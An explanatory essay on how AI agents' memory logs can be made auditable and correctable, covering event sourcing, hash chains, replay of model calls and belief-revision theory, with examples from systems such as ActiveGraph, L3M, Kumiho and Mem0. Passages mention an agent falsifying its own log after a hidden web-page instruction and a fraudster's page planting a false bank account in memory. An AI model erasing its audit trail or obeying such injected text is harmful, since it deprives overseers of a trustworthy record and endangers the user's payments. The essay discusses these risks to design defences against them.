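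A designer can write a new $f$ at any time and run it over the whole history. Young imagines a shop that wants to know which items customers remove from their carts in the five minutes before they pay. If the shop has stored only the final carts, it has to start collecting the data now, whereas an event-sourced shop can get the answer for every year it has been open. Similarly, Mara could ask in July which past orders relied on delivery times from Lyon, although nobody had thought to ask this in March.

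This freedom creates a problem for an auditor, because a new $f$ also changes the views computed for past dates. To see what the assistant was working from on June 5, she needs the version of $f$ that was running then. Young's rule is never to edit such a function, only to add a new one beside it. Fowler suggests recording changes to the processing rules as events too, which would put each version of $f$ in the log with a date.

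Sometimes the date of reading matters as well. In *Springdrift*, a stored fact loses confidence with age according to

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where $c_0$ is the original confidence, $t$ is the fact's age and $h$ is 30 days by default. A fact stored at 0.8 counts for 0.4 a month later, although nothing in the file has changed. At startup, the software also loads only the last 30 days of facts into its fast index by default. If it restarted in June, Mara's remark from March would still be in the files, but the agent's ordinary memory search would miss it.

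Replaying a long history takes time. Young's example is the order book for one share on a stock exchange, which might collect five million events by mid-afternoon. Programs usually avoid a full replay by loading a snapshot, a stored copy of the state after some event $k$, and applying only the later events. Since the first $k$ events never change, the snapshot stays correct as long as $f$ does. A language model's summary of an old conversation may look similar, but it is less safe because the model may write something different if asked to summarise the conversation again, whereas anyone can recompute a deleted snapshot exactly.

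### Correcting an entry without changing it

Any long log will contain mistakes, and the only way to correct one is to add another entry. Accountants have long corrected mistakes this way. *Whoops, I Did It Again*, a book chapter by Young, describes an accountant who transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000. She could send $9,000 back, which would fix the balances but leave later readers to work out what she had meant to do. Accountants generally prefer to reverse the whole $10,000 and then enter the $1,000 separately. Developers call a reversal like this a compensating entry, because it cancels the effect of an earlier entry without changing its text.

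The same preference makes sense for an agent's memory. Entry 6 both withdraws Lyon and supplies Porto. It would be clearer as two entries, one retracting entry 1 and one stating the new fact. An auditor could then quickly see that Mara had made a mistake and that Orlo had not moved from Lyon to Porto.

Some events have no natural opposite. A credit cancels a debit, but a freight yard that logs "truck left" may have no event for correcting a scan of the wrong truck. The chapter's solution is a general "cancelled" event that points to the entry it cancels. Databases handle deletion similarly, with a tombstone, an entry that marks an earlier one as deleted. The function $f$ then leaves the earlier entry out of the view, but its text stays in the log. *Springdrift* has a housekeeping routine that merges near-duplicate cases and prunes old ones. Such a routine is compatible with an append-only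 log only if it adds tombstones and leaves the files as they are.

One correction can affect many later results. In a trading example from *Whoops, I Did It Again*, a firm buys 100 shares at $88.90 and another 100 at $88.95, then sells 100 at $88.98. The program matches the sale with the most recent purchase and logs a profit of $3. Then the purchase at $88.95 turns out to be invalid. The program goes back to the last point at which the firm held no shares, replays the trades from there without the invalid purchase, and appends a profit of $8. Both figures stay in the log, and the second is linked to the correction that caused it, so a trader can find out why his profit changed.

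This works well because profit is a calculation. But an agent's conclusions often come from a language model, which might produce different text the second time from the same facts.

### Where Orlo was, and where the agent thought it was

In entry 5, the assistant recorded on June 10 that Orlo had moved on June 1. Valid time is when a fact held in the world, and transaction time is when the system recorded it. Fowler, in *Temporal Patterns*, calls them actual time and record time. His example is a company that ran its payroll on February 25 believing that an employee's rate was $100. If the company later learns that the rate was different, it has to keep both the rate as it knows it now and the rate as it knew it on February 25. It needs the second to explain the check it printed, which the tax authorities may well ask about.

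The two dates also come from different places. In webinar slides, the software company JUXT (2023) explains that an application maintains valid times and may revise them for the past, present or future, while the database sets transaction times and only adds to them. In Mara's log, June 1 is the date she gave, which could be wrong, while June 10 comes from the software's clock.

$L(v, t)$ is Orlo's location on date $v$ according to the entries recorded by date $t$. To answer "Where was Orlo in March?", the software uses all the entries recorded by today and computes $L(\text{March 20},\, \text{today})$, which is Porto. To answer "Where did the agent think Orlo was in March?", it uses only the first three entries, which were all the log contained at that time, and computes $L(\text{March 20},\, \text{March 20})$, which is Lyon. The table gives the answers for two dates as the log grew.

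| Orlo's location on | Entries up to June 5 | Entries up to June 15 | Entries up to June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Lyon | Lyon | Porto |
| June 5 | Lyon | Gdansk | Gdansk |

An auditor judging whether the June 5 order was sensible should look at the bottom left cell. Mara, trying to work out why the bearings arrived late, should look at the bottom right cell, because the parcel really came from Gdansk. Answering both questions requires both kinds of date. With only transaction times, Orlo would seem to have moved on June 10, and with only valid times, the assistant would seem to have had a record of the move on June 1 and ignored it.

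Zep, a memory service for agents, keeps both times. Its engine, Graphiti, stores a fact such as "Orlo ships from Lyon" as a link in a graph with four timestamps. Two record when the fact began and ceased to be true, and two record when the system added and retired it. When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related older ones. If the new fact conflicts with an old one over the same period, Graphiti keeps the old fact but sets its end to the start of the new one. After Mara's message of June 10, Graphiti would set the link to Lyon to end on June 1 and record June 10 as the date it retired the link.

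This works for a supplier that has moved. It works less well for Mara's later correction, because a fact that was never true has no correct end date. Closing the interval also changes a stored record by adding an end date received in June to an entry from March. An auditor who reconstructs the view of June 5 has to know to ignore that date. A strictly append-only system would add the closing date as a separate entry. Graphiti also gives priority to newer information, so the objection to the Success postulate applies here too, and a fraudster's page could close the interval of Orlo's correct bank account.

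### How to tell whether somebody has changed the log

An auditor can rely on these answers only if nobody has altered the entries. Leaving a delete command out of the program prevents accidental deletions, but anyone who can write to the disk can still edit the file.

Young saw this happen while working on betting systems. In one type of bet, players had to pick the winners of six races. Because the communication lines were slow, each betting site kept its tickets until after the fourth race and then sent on only those that could still win. An insider placed a bet that covered every horse in the last two races, watched the first four, and then edited the ticket on the site's disk to name the four winners. Long shots won the last two races, so his tickets were almost the only winning ones, which drew scrutiny. He would probably have got away with it if more popular horses had won those races.

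Young's remedy is to write every bet to a drive that physically cannot overwrite data and to compute everything else from that drive. An insider could still copy the drive, omitting the records he doesn't like, and replace the original with the copy. The program therefore writes a short code to the drive every 250 milliseconds, deriving each code from the previous one by a cryptographic method that the insider could not reproduce while switching the cables.

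A hash chain applies a similar idea to the entries themselves. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. For a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Each hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point. If someone edits entry 4 to hide the order of June 5, $h_4$, $h_5$ and $h_6$ no longer match the entries.

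Someone who can edit the entries can probably recompute those three hashes too, so the chain helps only if another person has a copy of a later hash. Suppose the software sent $h_6$ to Mara's accountant on June 20. Any change to the first six entries would then produce a hash that differs from his. His copy is only 32 bytes, and he can't read the log from it. Entries added since the last hash he received aren't protected, and somebody could rewrite or delete them without his noticing. Sending him a hash every hour instead of every month would leave fewer entries unprotected.

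To check a single old entry against $h_6$, the accountant would need all the later entries as well. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this cheaper. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. For four entries:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(H(e_1), H(e_2)),\; H(H(e_3), H(e_4))\big)$$

To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, Mara supplies $e_3$, $H(e_4)$ and $H(H(e_1), H(e_2))$. The accountant computes the root from these and compares it with the root he received earlier. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Mara can therefore show a supplier the entry for one order and keep the rest of the log private. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The public logs of website security certificates use Merkle trees for both kinds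 of proof.

None of this helps if the agent keeps its own log, because it could write a false history and compute valid hashes for it. It might falsify the log without bad intentions, by following an instruction hidden in a web page to remove the traces or by deleting an entry that looked like a duplicate. Designers therefore have a different program write the log. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system for software projects in which agents can only propose changes, and a conventional program called the orchestrator checks the proposals and writes the log. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent never has permission to write to any agent's log.

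L3M has one exception. A human can grant an agent an unrestricted command line, and a single command can then reach the repository where the logs are stored. The only remaining safeguard is a review of each command before it runs, which the human can switch off. For an agent with that permission, the log is only as trustworthy as the review, unless someone outside the machine has a recent hash.

### Replaying an agent that calls a model

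Replay is more complicated when a program interacts with outside systems. As Fowler points out, replaying a payment must not send the money twice, so the program has to disconnect the payment system first. If a program looked up an exchange rate on December 5 and someone replays the event on December 20, the program also needs the December 5 rate. One solution is to store every outside reply when it arrives. For an agent, the language model is one of these outside systems. The same prompt can produce different text each time, so the software has to store what the model wrote.

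*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime (the software that runs an agent) built on this principle. In ActiveGraph, pieces of code called behaviors react to new events and append events of their own. Under a determinism contract, behaviors may not read the clock, draw random numbers or depend on global data that changes. They may contact models and tools only through the runtime, which stores the replies. The runtime files each model reply under a hash of the complete request, including the messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. If a behavior makes the same request during a replay, the runtime returns the stored reply instead of calling the model again.

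ActiveGraph doesn't prevent a developer from writing a behavior that breaks the contract. Strict replay detects the fault by running every behavior again, comparing the new events with the recorded ones and stopping at the first difference. The default mode is more lenient, reusing the recorded events but calling the model again if a developer has edited a prompt. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so both modes replay the complete log, which would be slow for an agent that had run for months.

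In ActiveGraph's demonstration, an agent researches three companies in 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced identical logs, but both used replies the developer had stored in advance. The result shows that the software is deterministic, but it does not show whether a live model would do the same work twice.

Strict replay shows that the stored replies lead to the stored results, but not that the model gave those replies. If someone rewrote a reply and the later events that depended on it, the replay would still show no mismatch. To rule this out, an overseer also needs the hash chain.

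ESAA's replay check is narrower. The orchestrator recomputes the view from the first event onward, hashes it and compares the result with a stored hash. A web page project with 49 events passed this check, as did a partly finished clinical dashboard with 86 events and four different models. Because the hash covers only the view, the check can miss changes to the history. Young points out that a customer who puts three items in a cart and takes one out ends up with the same cart as one who puts in two. Mara's log has the same weakness. After June 20, somebody could delete entry 1 without changing the view, because entry 6 had already replaced Lyon. But an auditor needs entry 1 to understand the order of June 5.

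L3M controls the order of events by letting only one process, the sequencer, write to the log. Messages, tool results and model replies wait in a queue until the sequencer appends them. It then computes from the log what the agent should do next and stores that decision before acting on it. If the computer crashes, the next process can read the log to see what was under way, but it can't tell whether an order to Orlo went out just before the crash. The software has to ask Orlo, or resend the order in a form that Orlo's system will recognise as a duplicate.

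To undo part of a session, L3M appends a rewind entry, and the view leaves out everything after the chosen point. The software also uses saved copies to restore the files that the agent changed. It can't take back a web request or anything else that has left the machine. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the saved copies last only until Git, the version-control program that stores them, clears out old data.

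In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) describes a system in which agents propose actions and a separate program, the meta-agent, checks each proposal against a list of fixed rules. Sterling proves an Audit Log Integrity theorem for this system: every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and nothing changes an entry later. If the meta-agent refuses a proposal or passes it to a human, the entry names the rule that prevented approval. Suppose Mara has a rule that the assistant may pay only accounts she has confirmed. If the assistant proposes to pay the fraudster's account, the log will contain a refusal that names this rule.

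Sterling calls the theorem "purely structural", and the proof concerns a mathematical model of the program. The theorem establishes when entries appear and what they look like, but it doesn't ensure that the necessary rules exist. If Mara had never written her rule, the meta-agent would have approved the payment, and the log would have recorded the approval just as accurately.

### What the log leaves out

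Hashes and replays can't show that an entry is true. Nakajima's demonstration links the claim that a company's revenue grew by 28% to its source document and to the model call that extracted it. A reader can follow those links and check that the document contains the figure, but the document may be wrong. Sterling leaves the recording of outside signals to other software, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

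A log may also be incomplete, because it contains only what passes through the software that writes it. If Mara's assistant can place an order by some route that the runtime doesn't record, the order will be missing and all the hashes will still match. Designers also sometimes leave things out of a log on purpose. For its second project, ESAA cut its kinds of event from 15 to five and stopped recording each file change, on the grounds that readers could infer the changes from the completed tasks. This saved little space, since the log of 86 events took up only about 15 kilobytes, and an inference is poor evidence if someone disputes that a change happened. L3M records far more, but it doesn't log the short notes it adds to each request, so reconstructing exactly what the model read also requires the right version of those notes. The best way to test completeness is to compare the log with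 a record that someone else keeps. Mara can check the orders in the log against her bank statement and Orlo's invoices.

An overseer will find it hardest to establish why the agent acted. Entry 4 lists the two-day estimate as something the assistant used. At most, this means the estimate was in the prompt or the model gave it as a reason. The assistant might have ordered the bearings that day even without the estimate.

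ActiveGraph could help settle such a question because it lets an auditor fork a run, which means copying the log up to a chosen event, changing something and letting the agent continue from there. The stored replies cover the part before the fork, so a change at step 150 of a 200-step run requires rerunning only the steps from 150 onward. For Mara's assistant, the auditor could fork just before the order, remove the two-day estimate and see whether the assistant still places the order. But the steps after the fork need a live model, whose answers vary, so a single run would prove little. The auditor would have to run the fork many times both with and without the estimate, and compare how often the assistant placed the order. She would also need the model that the assistant was using on June 5, which its provider may have withdrawn by then.

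## Does a rational agent need to keep the history of its beliefs?

An auditor needs Mara's log to find out what the assistant knew in June, but the assistant may not need it. If its current view is correct, it could in principle delete the messages that led to that view and keep buying parts.

Suppose one assistant hears that Orlo ships from Lyon and then that its parts arrive in two days, while another hears the same two claims in reverse order. Both assistants believe both claims. Then the carrier says that parcels from Lyon never arrive in two days, so each assistant has to give up at least one of them. If each keeps the claim it heard later of the two, the first stops believing that Orlo ships from Lyon, and the second stops believing that the parts arrive in two days. They now disagree, although they held the same beliefs before the carrier's news.

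### Ranking the possibilities

AGM barely addresses such cases. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2017), in *Putting More Dynamics in Revision with Memory*, call it static because its postulates connect only the old beliefs, the new information and the resulting beliefs. The postulates do not require an agent's second revision to depend on how it made the first. Almeida and Casals point out that Jon Doyle had already identified "change of mind" over time as a separate problem.

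Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, replace the belief set with an epistemic state, which contains the agent's beliefs and whatever else it needs to revise them. According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), this includes the agent's strategy for revising. Theorists usually represent the state as a ranking of situations from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. A situation is one complete way things could be, such as "Orlo ships from Lyon and its parts do not arrive in two days". The agent believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations. When it receives new information, the highest-ranked situations in which that information is true become the new top.

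That settles what the agent believes now, but the rest of the ranking determines what it will believe after the next message. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (Liberatore, 2025) defines eight ways to rearrange the ranking. In lexicographic revision, the agent moves every situation in which the news is true above every situation in which it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. In natural revision, it moves to the top only the most plausible situations in which the news is true, and keeps the others in their old order.

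The table follows an assistant that starts with no opinions and hears about Lyon first. "Both" means that Orlo ships from Lyon and its parts arrive in two days. The sign > means "more plausible than", and = means "equally plausible".

| News | Lexicographic revision | Natural revision |
|---|---|---|
| Orlo ships from Lyon | both = Lyon only > two days only = neither | both = Lyon only > two days only = neither |
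| Its parts arrive in two days | both > two days only > Lyon only > neither | both > Lyon only > two days only = neither |
| Not both | two days only > Lyon only > neither > both | Lyon only > both > two days only = neither |

After the second message, the assistant has the same beliefs under lexicographic revision as under natural revision. After the third, it gives up its belief about Lyon if it uses lexicographic revision, and its belief about the two-day delivery if it uses natural revision.

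### Four postulates for repeated revision

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates to limit how the ranking can change. Each concerns an agent that receives two pieces of information, one after the other.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| C1 | If the second implies the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had from the second alone. |
| C2 | If the second contradicts the first, the agent also ends up with the beliefs it would have had from the second alone. |
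| C3 | If the second alone would have left the agent believing the first, the agent believes the first after receiving both. |
| C4 | If the second alone would not have made the agent reject the first, the agent does not reject the first after receiving both. |

Each of the four postulates is equivalent to a simple condition on the ranking. When news arrives, the situations in which it is true keep their order among themselves (C1), and so do those in which it is false (C2). A situation in which the news is true never becomes less plausible relative to one in which it is false (C3 and C4). Lexicographic and natural revision both meet these conditions, so the postulates allow either result in the table.

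When a second message implies the first, C1 guarantees that deleting the first leaves the assistant's beliefs unchanged, but only until the next message. The first message may therefore still matter, although *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes its own version of C1 as making the first revision redundant. Suppose Mara says that Orlo is in France and later that it is in Lyon. The second remark implies the first, so at this point the assistant would have the same beliefs without the first. Then Mara learns that Orlo is not in Lyon and tells the assistant. Under lexicographic revision, an assistant that heard both earlier remarks still believes that Orlo is in France, while one that heard only the second has no opinion on the country.

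Konieczny and Pino Pérez object to C2. Suppose Mara forwards a company profile with twenty facts about Orlo, the assistant treats it as one long sentence, and the fax number turns out to be wrong. C2 requires the assistant to believe what it would have believed if the profile had never arrived, so it loses the other nineteen facts unless it already believed them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggest treating C2 as optional. It suits an agent that stops trusting a source after one error, but other agents should remove only the incorrect part.

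Mara needs both kinds of behaviour. The assistant should keep Orlo's opening hours if only the fax number is wrong, but discard the price list if the bank account on the same page is fake. A ranking of situations doesn't record who said what, so the assistant needs some record of its sources to tell the two cases apart. The result also depends on how the software divides up messages. If it had stored the profile as twenty separate entries, lexicographic revision would have removed only the fax number.

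*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* shows that the postulates also conflict with an axiom by Rohit Parikh, under which new information about one topic should not change beliefs about unrelated topics. A designer therefore can't simply add both to AGM, even though Parikh's axiom is one of the obvious ways to stop an assistant from forgetting all its suppliers after one late delivery.

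### Revision as a fold

Konieczny and Pino Pérez define a family of operators that they call revision with memory. Each piece of information $\varphi$ comes with its own ranking of situations, $\le_\varphi$. The agent uses this ranking first and its old ranking, $\Psi$, only to break ties. For any two situations $I$ and $J$:

$$I \le_{\Psi \circ \varphi} J \quad\text{iff}\quad I <_\varphi J \;\text{ or }\; (I \simeq_\varphi J \text{ and } I \le_\Psi J)$$

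If $\le_\varphi$ has only two levels, true and false, this is lexicographic revision, the only member of the family that satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Other members use more levels. For example, after reading Orlo's profile, the assistant could rank situations in which nineteen of the facts are true above those in which only eighteen are. When the fax number turns out to be wrong, the assistant keeps the other nineteen facts, but this violates C2.

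This is a fold, like the one that turns a log into a current view. It starts with a ranking in which all situations are tied, and each input produces a new ranking from the old one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare this with an older operator that uses only the current beliefs. After "Lyon", "two days" and "not both", the older operator yields only that exactly one of the first two is true, because it does not keep their order.

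If the assistant keeps its log, it can also recompute the ranking with a different function. This could be useful because the whole family follows a principle that *A framework for iterated revision* (2000) calls "strong primacy of update". Every situation in which the latest news is true becomes more plausible than every situation in which it is false. That is a bad policy if the latest news is a fraudster's web page. With the log, a designer could apply web pages first and Mara's own remarks last, whatever order they arrived in. If the assistant had stored only the finished ranking, the designer could no longer separate the effects of the web pages from those of Mara's remarks.

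### When an old entry can go

Storing the ranking instead of the log doesn't necessarily save space either. With $n$ yes-or-no sentences there are $2^n$ situations to rank, so 30 sentences give more than a billion. Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, reports that the most compact of the four common ways to store a ranking is a sequence of lexicographic revisions. Such a sequence is itself a history, although it can be shorter than the agent's actual one.

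Liberatore then works out when the agent can delete the oldest revision in such a sequence without changing the ranking. The oldest input is redundant if every combination of the later inputs being true or false settles whether the oldest input is true. Because the ranking stays the same, deleting that input doesn't affect any of the agent's future revisions.

With only one later input, an agent can delete the older sentence without changing its future behavior in four cases: the older sentence is a contradiction, a logical truth, equivalent to the later one, or equivalent to the later one's negation. As an example of the last case, suppose Mara says that Orlo ships from Lyon and then says that it doesn't. An assistant that started with no opinions can delete her first remark and never behave differently, but an auditor would still need that remark to explain any order placed between the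 two.

Redundancy is harder to spot with more inputs. Suppose the assistant learns that Orlo's parts arrive in two days if and only if Orlo ships from Lyon. It then learns, as two separate inputs, that Orlo ships from Lyon and that its parts arrive in two days. Neither later input implies the first on its own, but together they do, so the first is redundant.

A redundant entry stays redundant however many new ones the agent adds, but it may no longer be redundant once other entries are removed, as will sometimes happen in a memory that has to be correctable. Suppose Mara, the assistant's owner, tells it in March that Orlo ships from Lyon, and in May it reads the same thing on a web page. Her remark is now redundant, so a cleanup program deletes it. In June she discovers that the page is fraudulent and has everything from it removed. The assistant now has no record of where Orlo ships from,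 because the program deleted what Mara told it.

Checking for redundancy is also hard in general. For lexicographic revisions, the problem is coNP-complete even with two inputs, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Two inputs are easy to check if both are Horn formulas, roughly rules of the form "if $a$ and $b$, then $c$", but the problem is hard again for long sequences of Horn formulas. Liberatore does not think this rules out practical use, since modern solvers can often solve large problems of this type. He gives a translation that allows these solvers to be used to check whether two histories are equivalent.

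Mixing kinds of revision makes the problem even harder. In the 2025 paper, Liberatore proves this, under standard assumptions, for a single natural revision followed by a single "severe" one, which also erases some of the old distinctions in the ranking. An agent that used one method for its owner's remarks and another for web pages could run into the same difficulty. Real entries are also in English, so a program would first have to translate them into logic. Only exact duplicates are easy to find, and as the web page example shows, a duplicate from a second source may be worth keeping.

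### Harman's case for forgetting reasons

People manage without a log of their beliefs. Liberatore remarks that most knowledge is "just there", with no memory of how it was learned. Earlier, the philosopher Gilbert Harman built a theory of rational belief around this fact in *Change in View* (1986).

Harman contrasts the foundations theory of belief revision with the coherence theory, which he prefers. According to the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only while she has an adequate reason for it, so she has to keep track of her reasons. According to the coherence theory, she may keep a belief until she has a particular reason to doubt it. Harman argues mainly that people hardly ever keep track of their reasons, so if the foundations theory were right, they would have to give up almost everything they believe, which is absurd. He also thinks they are right not to keep track,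 because memory and attention are limited and a mind that stored every step of every inference would fill up with clutter.

In one of Harman's examples, a student named Karen receives aptitude scores that are high for music and low for history, although she has done badly in music and well in history. She concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. Under the foundations theory, she should drop both conclusions. Under Harman's theory, she should drop them if she believes her reasons for them were bad, but she need not drop them just because she has no reason in mind. If she no longer connects her opinion of the history course with the scores, she may keep it.

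A foundationalist can reply that this makes retraction depend on luck. Karen corrects her opinion of the history course only if she happens to remember where it came from. If she has forgotten, she can't come to believe that her reasons were bad, so the mistake survives. Mara's assistant is in the same position when it reads "Orlo parts arrive in two days" in its store without any mention of Lyon.

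For software, the foundationalist has the better case. Harman's argument depends largely on the limits of human memory, but software can store a link from a conclusion to its sources in a few bytes. His worry about clutter still applies to the context window, but the software can keep the links in the log and fetch them only when somebody corrects something. Getting the links right is harder. Liu and Zhao found that the passages a memory system cites often don't support what it wrote. A retraction that follows bad links will miss some conclusions that it should have removed and remove others that were sound.

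### Kumiho

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory system that keeps the history of its beliefs and comes with proofs that it follows the theory of belief revision. Kumiho's basic unit is an item, such as "Orlo's location". Each item has numbered revisions, which are snapshots of its content that the software never changes. (Park also uses "revision" for the operation of revising beliefs.) A tag, such as "current", is a pointer that the software can move from one revision to another.

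When Mara reports the move to Gdansk, the software adds revision 2, "ships from Gdansk", to the item. It draws a "supersedes" edge from revision 2 to revision 1, "ships from Lyon", and then moves the "current" tag to revision 2. Kumiho's belief base is the content of all tagged revisions, so "ships from Lyon" leaves the belief base but stays in the graph. To retract a belief without replacing it, the software removes the tag or marks the whole item as deprecated, which hides the item from ordinary searches.

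Kumiho also records every movement of a tag. An auditor can look up where "current" pointed on June 5 and get Lyon without replaying a log. If the correction was itself a mistake, Mara can have the tag moved back, and the history will show that too. But the tag history provides only transaction times, so June 1, the date of the actual move, is in memory only if the agent wrote it into the text.

The definition includes every tagged revision in the belief base, even one that has been superseded. In Park's first example, a second tag called "initial" stays on revision 1 of a design decision after "current" has moved to revision 3, so the superseded text is still in the belief base. For the definition to work as intended, only some tags should count.

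### What Kumiho's proofs cover

Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five of the eight AGM revision postulates, from Success to Extensionality (K\*2 to K\*6), as well as Relevance and Core-retainment. The proofs use a simple logic whose basic sentences are triples of an item, a field and a value, such as ⟨Orlo's location, summary, "ships from Lyon"⟩. No triple implies or contradicts any other. Park chose a weak logic because earlier researchers had proved that the description logics behind many knowledge graphs cannot satisfy the AGM postulates.

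Success holds because the new revision contains the new information and has a tag, and Inclusion holds because the operation adds nothing else. Extensionality holds because two triples in this logic are equivalent only if they are identical. A drawback is that "ships from Lyon" and "is based in Lyon" count as unrelated sentences.

Consistency and Vacuity are harder to reconcile. If no triple contradicts any other, then "ships from Lyon" and "ships from Gdansk" are consistent, and Consistency is trivial because even a memory that listed both as current would satisfy it. But Vacuity requires an agent to give up nothing when new information is consistent with its beliefs, and Kumiho gives up Lyon. In the logic that Park defines, the ordinary act of superseding an entry therefore violates Vacuity. If Lyon and Gdansk do count as contradictory, replacing Lyon doesn't violate Vacuity, but Consistency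 then depends on something outside the proof to find every conflicting item. A rule that each item has only one value at a time would help, but Park lists limits such as "at most one active preference per topic" among the things the logic cannot express.

The proofs of Relevance and Core-retainment have a gap that Park partly acknowledges. Suppose one revision contains both "Orlo ships from Lyon" and "Orlo closes in August". To retract the Lyon belief, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole revision, so the August belief is lost too. Both postulates allow this only if the August belief helps to imply that Orlo ships from Lyon, which it doesn't. Park admits that adding the August belief back would not restore the Lyon belief, but argues that the two are sufficiently connected because they are stored in the same revision, which is a different and much weaker condition than the postulates require.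 Park's formal statement of Relevance also omits the requirement that distinguishes it from Core-retainment, so the two propositions are effectively the same.

Both postulates hold if every item contains a single belief, since a retraction then removes only its target. Kumiho supports this arrangement, but by default it replaces whole revisions and relies on the agent to copy the unchanged beliefs into the new one. Mara would do better to store one fact per item.

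A retraction may not last, because Kumiho removes only explicitly stored beliefs. If it retracts "Orlo parts arrive in two days" but keeps "Orlo ships from Lyon" and "parcels from Lyon take two days", the model can infer the first belief again from the other two.

Park rejects Recovery deliberately. If the agent retracts a belief and later adds it back, the beliefs that were stored beside it don't return. Park argues that the old revision is still in the graph, so anyone who wants the earlier state can openly move the tag back. This is a good way to handle a retraction that was itself a mistake, but it is less convincing as an argument against Recovery. The August closure disappeared only because it was stored next to Lyon. Its source had not been discredited, as the novel about Cleopatra had.

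The last two postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion (K\*7 and K\*8), remain open. To prove them, Park would need to find an entrenchment ordering that Kumiho's operations respect. The candidates are how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and a confidence score from a language model. Park suspects that the right choice varies with the type of belief, with recency deciding between preferences and the amount of evidence deciding between facts. This seems sensible, since an agent should accept a user's latest favourite colour but shouldn't accept a supplier's latest bank account just because it is the latest.

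Park also states, without proof, that the chain of "supersedes" edges corresponds to Darwiche and Pearl's framework. The chain orders the versions of one item by time, but it doesn't rank one item against another, which the assistant has to do when it learns that Lyon and two-day delivery can't both be right. A designer could compute such a ranking from the dates in the graph, but Kumiho has no function that does so.

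### Who notices the contradiction?

All these proofs start after the agent has decided which item to revise. In practice, a search or a language model makes that decision. If Mara says "Orlo has left France" and the software files this under a new item called "supplier news", the new entry doesn't supersede the Lyon one, and both stay current. Park says that translating ordinary language into triples comes before the formal theory, and that the quality of the translation limits the value of the guarantees.

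The deployed system can differ from the formal model. On February 5 the agent stored that a user's favourite colour was blue, and on February 7 the user corrected this to black. The software found the right item, added a revision and moved the tag. But a later search for "favorite color" returned both revisions, with blue first at a score of 4.70 and black second at 3.27. Under the formal model, an ordinary search shouldn't return a revision without a tag. The filter that Park describes could have let the old revision through because it excludes deprecated items, and an item with a new revision isn't deprecated. The agent's instructions are to prefer the newer memory when two conflict, so the right answer depends on the language model following them.

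Park also ran 49 automated tests covering the seven postulates, and Kumiho passed all of them. Each test creates some beliefs in an empty graph, revises or retracts them, and checks the result. The harder tests include ten revisions of one item in quick succession and chains of four dependent items. Such tests are useful for finding bugs, but they can miss violations of the postulates. Retracting one of two beliefs in the same revision violates Core-retainment, so the tests evidently either left that case out or checked a weaker condition.

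The tests also don't check whether any belief is true. If the assistant stores a fraudster's account as revision 2 of "Orlo's bank account", Kumiho will supersede the correct account and still satisfy Success. Park attributes Kumiho's 97.5% score on refusing unanswerable questions in LoCoMo, the long-term memory benchmark, to a memory that "contains no fabricated information". That may hold for the benchmark's conversations, but unchangeable records can still contain lies.

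Kumiho's other benchmark results don't show whether its approach to revision helps. On LoCoMo-Plus, where the agent has to connect a remark to something relevant from weeks or months earlier, Kumiho scored 93.3%, and the benchmark's creators scored it in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. The best published score for any other system was 45.7%. Park credits much of Kumiho's performance to a step in which a model imagines, when a memory is written, future situations where that memory might matter. Park also says that LoCoMo's questions don't require the agent to detect a contradiction or replace an old belief. According to Park, "the critical missing evaluation" is a benchmark with questions that an agent can answer only after revising its beliefs correctly.

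## Do agents use the current fact when the old one is still in memory?

Suppose Mara asks her assistant in July where Orlo ships from. The software may fail to retrieve the current fact, so the prompt says "Orlo ships from Lyon" and omits the change to Gdansk. Or the prompt may contain both facts and the model may still answer "Lyon", which is a failure to use the current one. Better search can fix only the retrieval failure.

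Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, compare memory designs by when the software picks the current value and what it does with the old one. Most systems follow one of three designs:

| Design | When the software picks the current value | Old value | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and decide at reading time | Each time someone asks | Stays, and is as easy to find as the new one | The agent uses the old value |
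| Overwrite or delete at writing time | When new information arrives | Gone | Nobody can undo a wrong update |
| Keep everything but maintain a current view | When new information arrives | Stays, marked as replaced | A wrong update holds until somebody notices it |

As *PACMI* (2026) points out, a stale memory may still be valid as a historical record.

### Mem0's two designs

Mem0 is a widely used memory service for agents, with an open-source version. Its developers have tried both overwriting and keeping everything. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier design, in which a model extracts the facts worth keeping after each exchange with the user. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory it contradicts, or do nothing. A variant that stores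 facts as a graph marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) announced a replacement algorithm in April that only adds facts. When Mara reports the move to Gdansk, the system stores the new fact and keeps the one about Lyon. Mem0 explained that updates had sometimes erased key information and deletions had removed facts that mattered later. An assistant that knows only a user's current city can't tell what she means by her old neighbourhood. Mem0 still described the add-only design in its September 2026 release.

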